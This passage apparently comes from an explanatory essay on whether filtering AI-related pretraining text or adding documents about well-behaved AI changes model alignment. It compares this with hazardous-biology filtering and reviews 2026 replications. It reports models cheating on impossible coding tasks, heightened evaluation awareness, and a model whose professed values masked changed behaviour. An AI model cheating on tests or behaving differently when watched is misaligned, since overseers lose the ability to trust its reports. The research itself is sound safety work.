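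Suppose misaligned choices fell from 45% to 41% after random removal, to 37% after removal of unrelated technical writing and fiction, and to 31% after removal of text about AI. The first 4 points would come from losing and repeating text, the next 4 from the kinds of text lost, and only the last 6 from the topic. Detecting differences this small would also take several runs per condition. Three runs of each of the four original conditions would have cost about $420,000. Starting every run from one checkpoint and changing only the midtraining would be far cheaper, but it would test late training, which had different effects in this experiment.

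### Comparison with hazardous biology

The unfiltered model came from an earlier experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that would lack knowledge related to biological weapons even after further training. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. Their stronger filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining text, about the same share as in the AI experiment.

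A second model had the same pretraining but a more selective filter in the final stage of training. In that stage, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and O'Brien and colleagues replaced those it rejected with flagged documents it had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. This is better than using random repeats as replacements because it preserves much of the vocabulary and style of the removed text. An equivalent for AI would be to replace stories of murderous robots with harmless articles about robots.

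O'Brien and colleagues also checked for shortcuts in their test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their four-option biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. They therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a stricter version that didn't list the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. They separately tested ordinary school and college biology and 53 unrelated subjects, and found only minor effects on general abilities.

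These checks make it easier to attribute the result to the removed topic. The result is also easier to measure, since a model either knows a technical fact or doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models less robust to attacks. Deception and power-seeking seem more like toxicity, because a model could learn about them from text about people, which a filter for discussion of AI wouldn't remove.

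*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that even if a filter catches every hazardous document, a model can still draw on safe text that supports the same task. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a document filter must discard a lot of harmless text to catch short relevant passages. With a token-level filter, the podcast advertisement could have stayed in the training data.

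Later training can also undo the removal. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning the hazardous material through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of it. But *DETER* (2026) describes smaller models, trained without medical text, that could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model after only about 100,000 tokens of it. The results don't necessarily conflict, because medicine is a broader topic and predicting text is a different measure from answering hard questions. In the AI experiment, post-training teaches every model about AI assistants, which may be one reason the filtered and unfiltered models became more alike.

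Adding text can also have unexpected effects. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false versions of the hazardous biology papers. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

### Replications in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a partial replication with models the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Between pretraining and reasoning training, the researchers trained one model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and another on the same amount about misbehaving AI. A third model received neither set. The researchers did no safety training, to keep its effects separate from those of the documents, and they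 didn't test the filter.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models came out in the expected order, though with smaller differences. That order did not hold across seven chat tests, where the models given either set of documents did as well as or better than the model given none. The two models given documents scored about the same on five of these tests, and each did better on one of the other two. In tests where models carried out tasks, such as impossible coding problems that could lead them to cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

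Without the misbehavior condition, a researcher would have credited the good examples for the improvement on the chat tests. OpenAI suggests the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. It also says the documents may have increased evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) included a control missing from the original study, a model trained on an equal amount of unrelated text. The researchers invented a world in which AIs assign trading ships either by the rules of a charter or by price. They trained some models on documents about AIs that follow the charter and others on documents about AIs that maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice.

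When the principles later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% if 2% of the examples favored profit over the charter. In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so an evaluator who only asked about their values would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents need to demonstrate the desired behavior or can describe it instead. The examples now demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. For the model GLM-4.5-Air, training on charter documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. The improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those two rules with the same amount of description. Most of these results, like those of Tice and colleagues, come from one training run per condition.

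The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training. Tice and colleagues' results for the filter fit this view, since its benefit fell to 4 points after post-training. Their results for the documents about well-behaved AI fit less well, since the model trained on them was still 22 points below the unfiltered one after identical post-training. But that post-training dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, not with AIs that deceive or seek power, so a developer who targeted deception and power-seeking directly might find a smaller difference.
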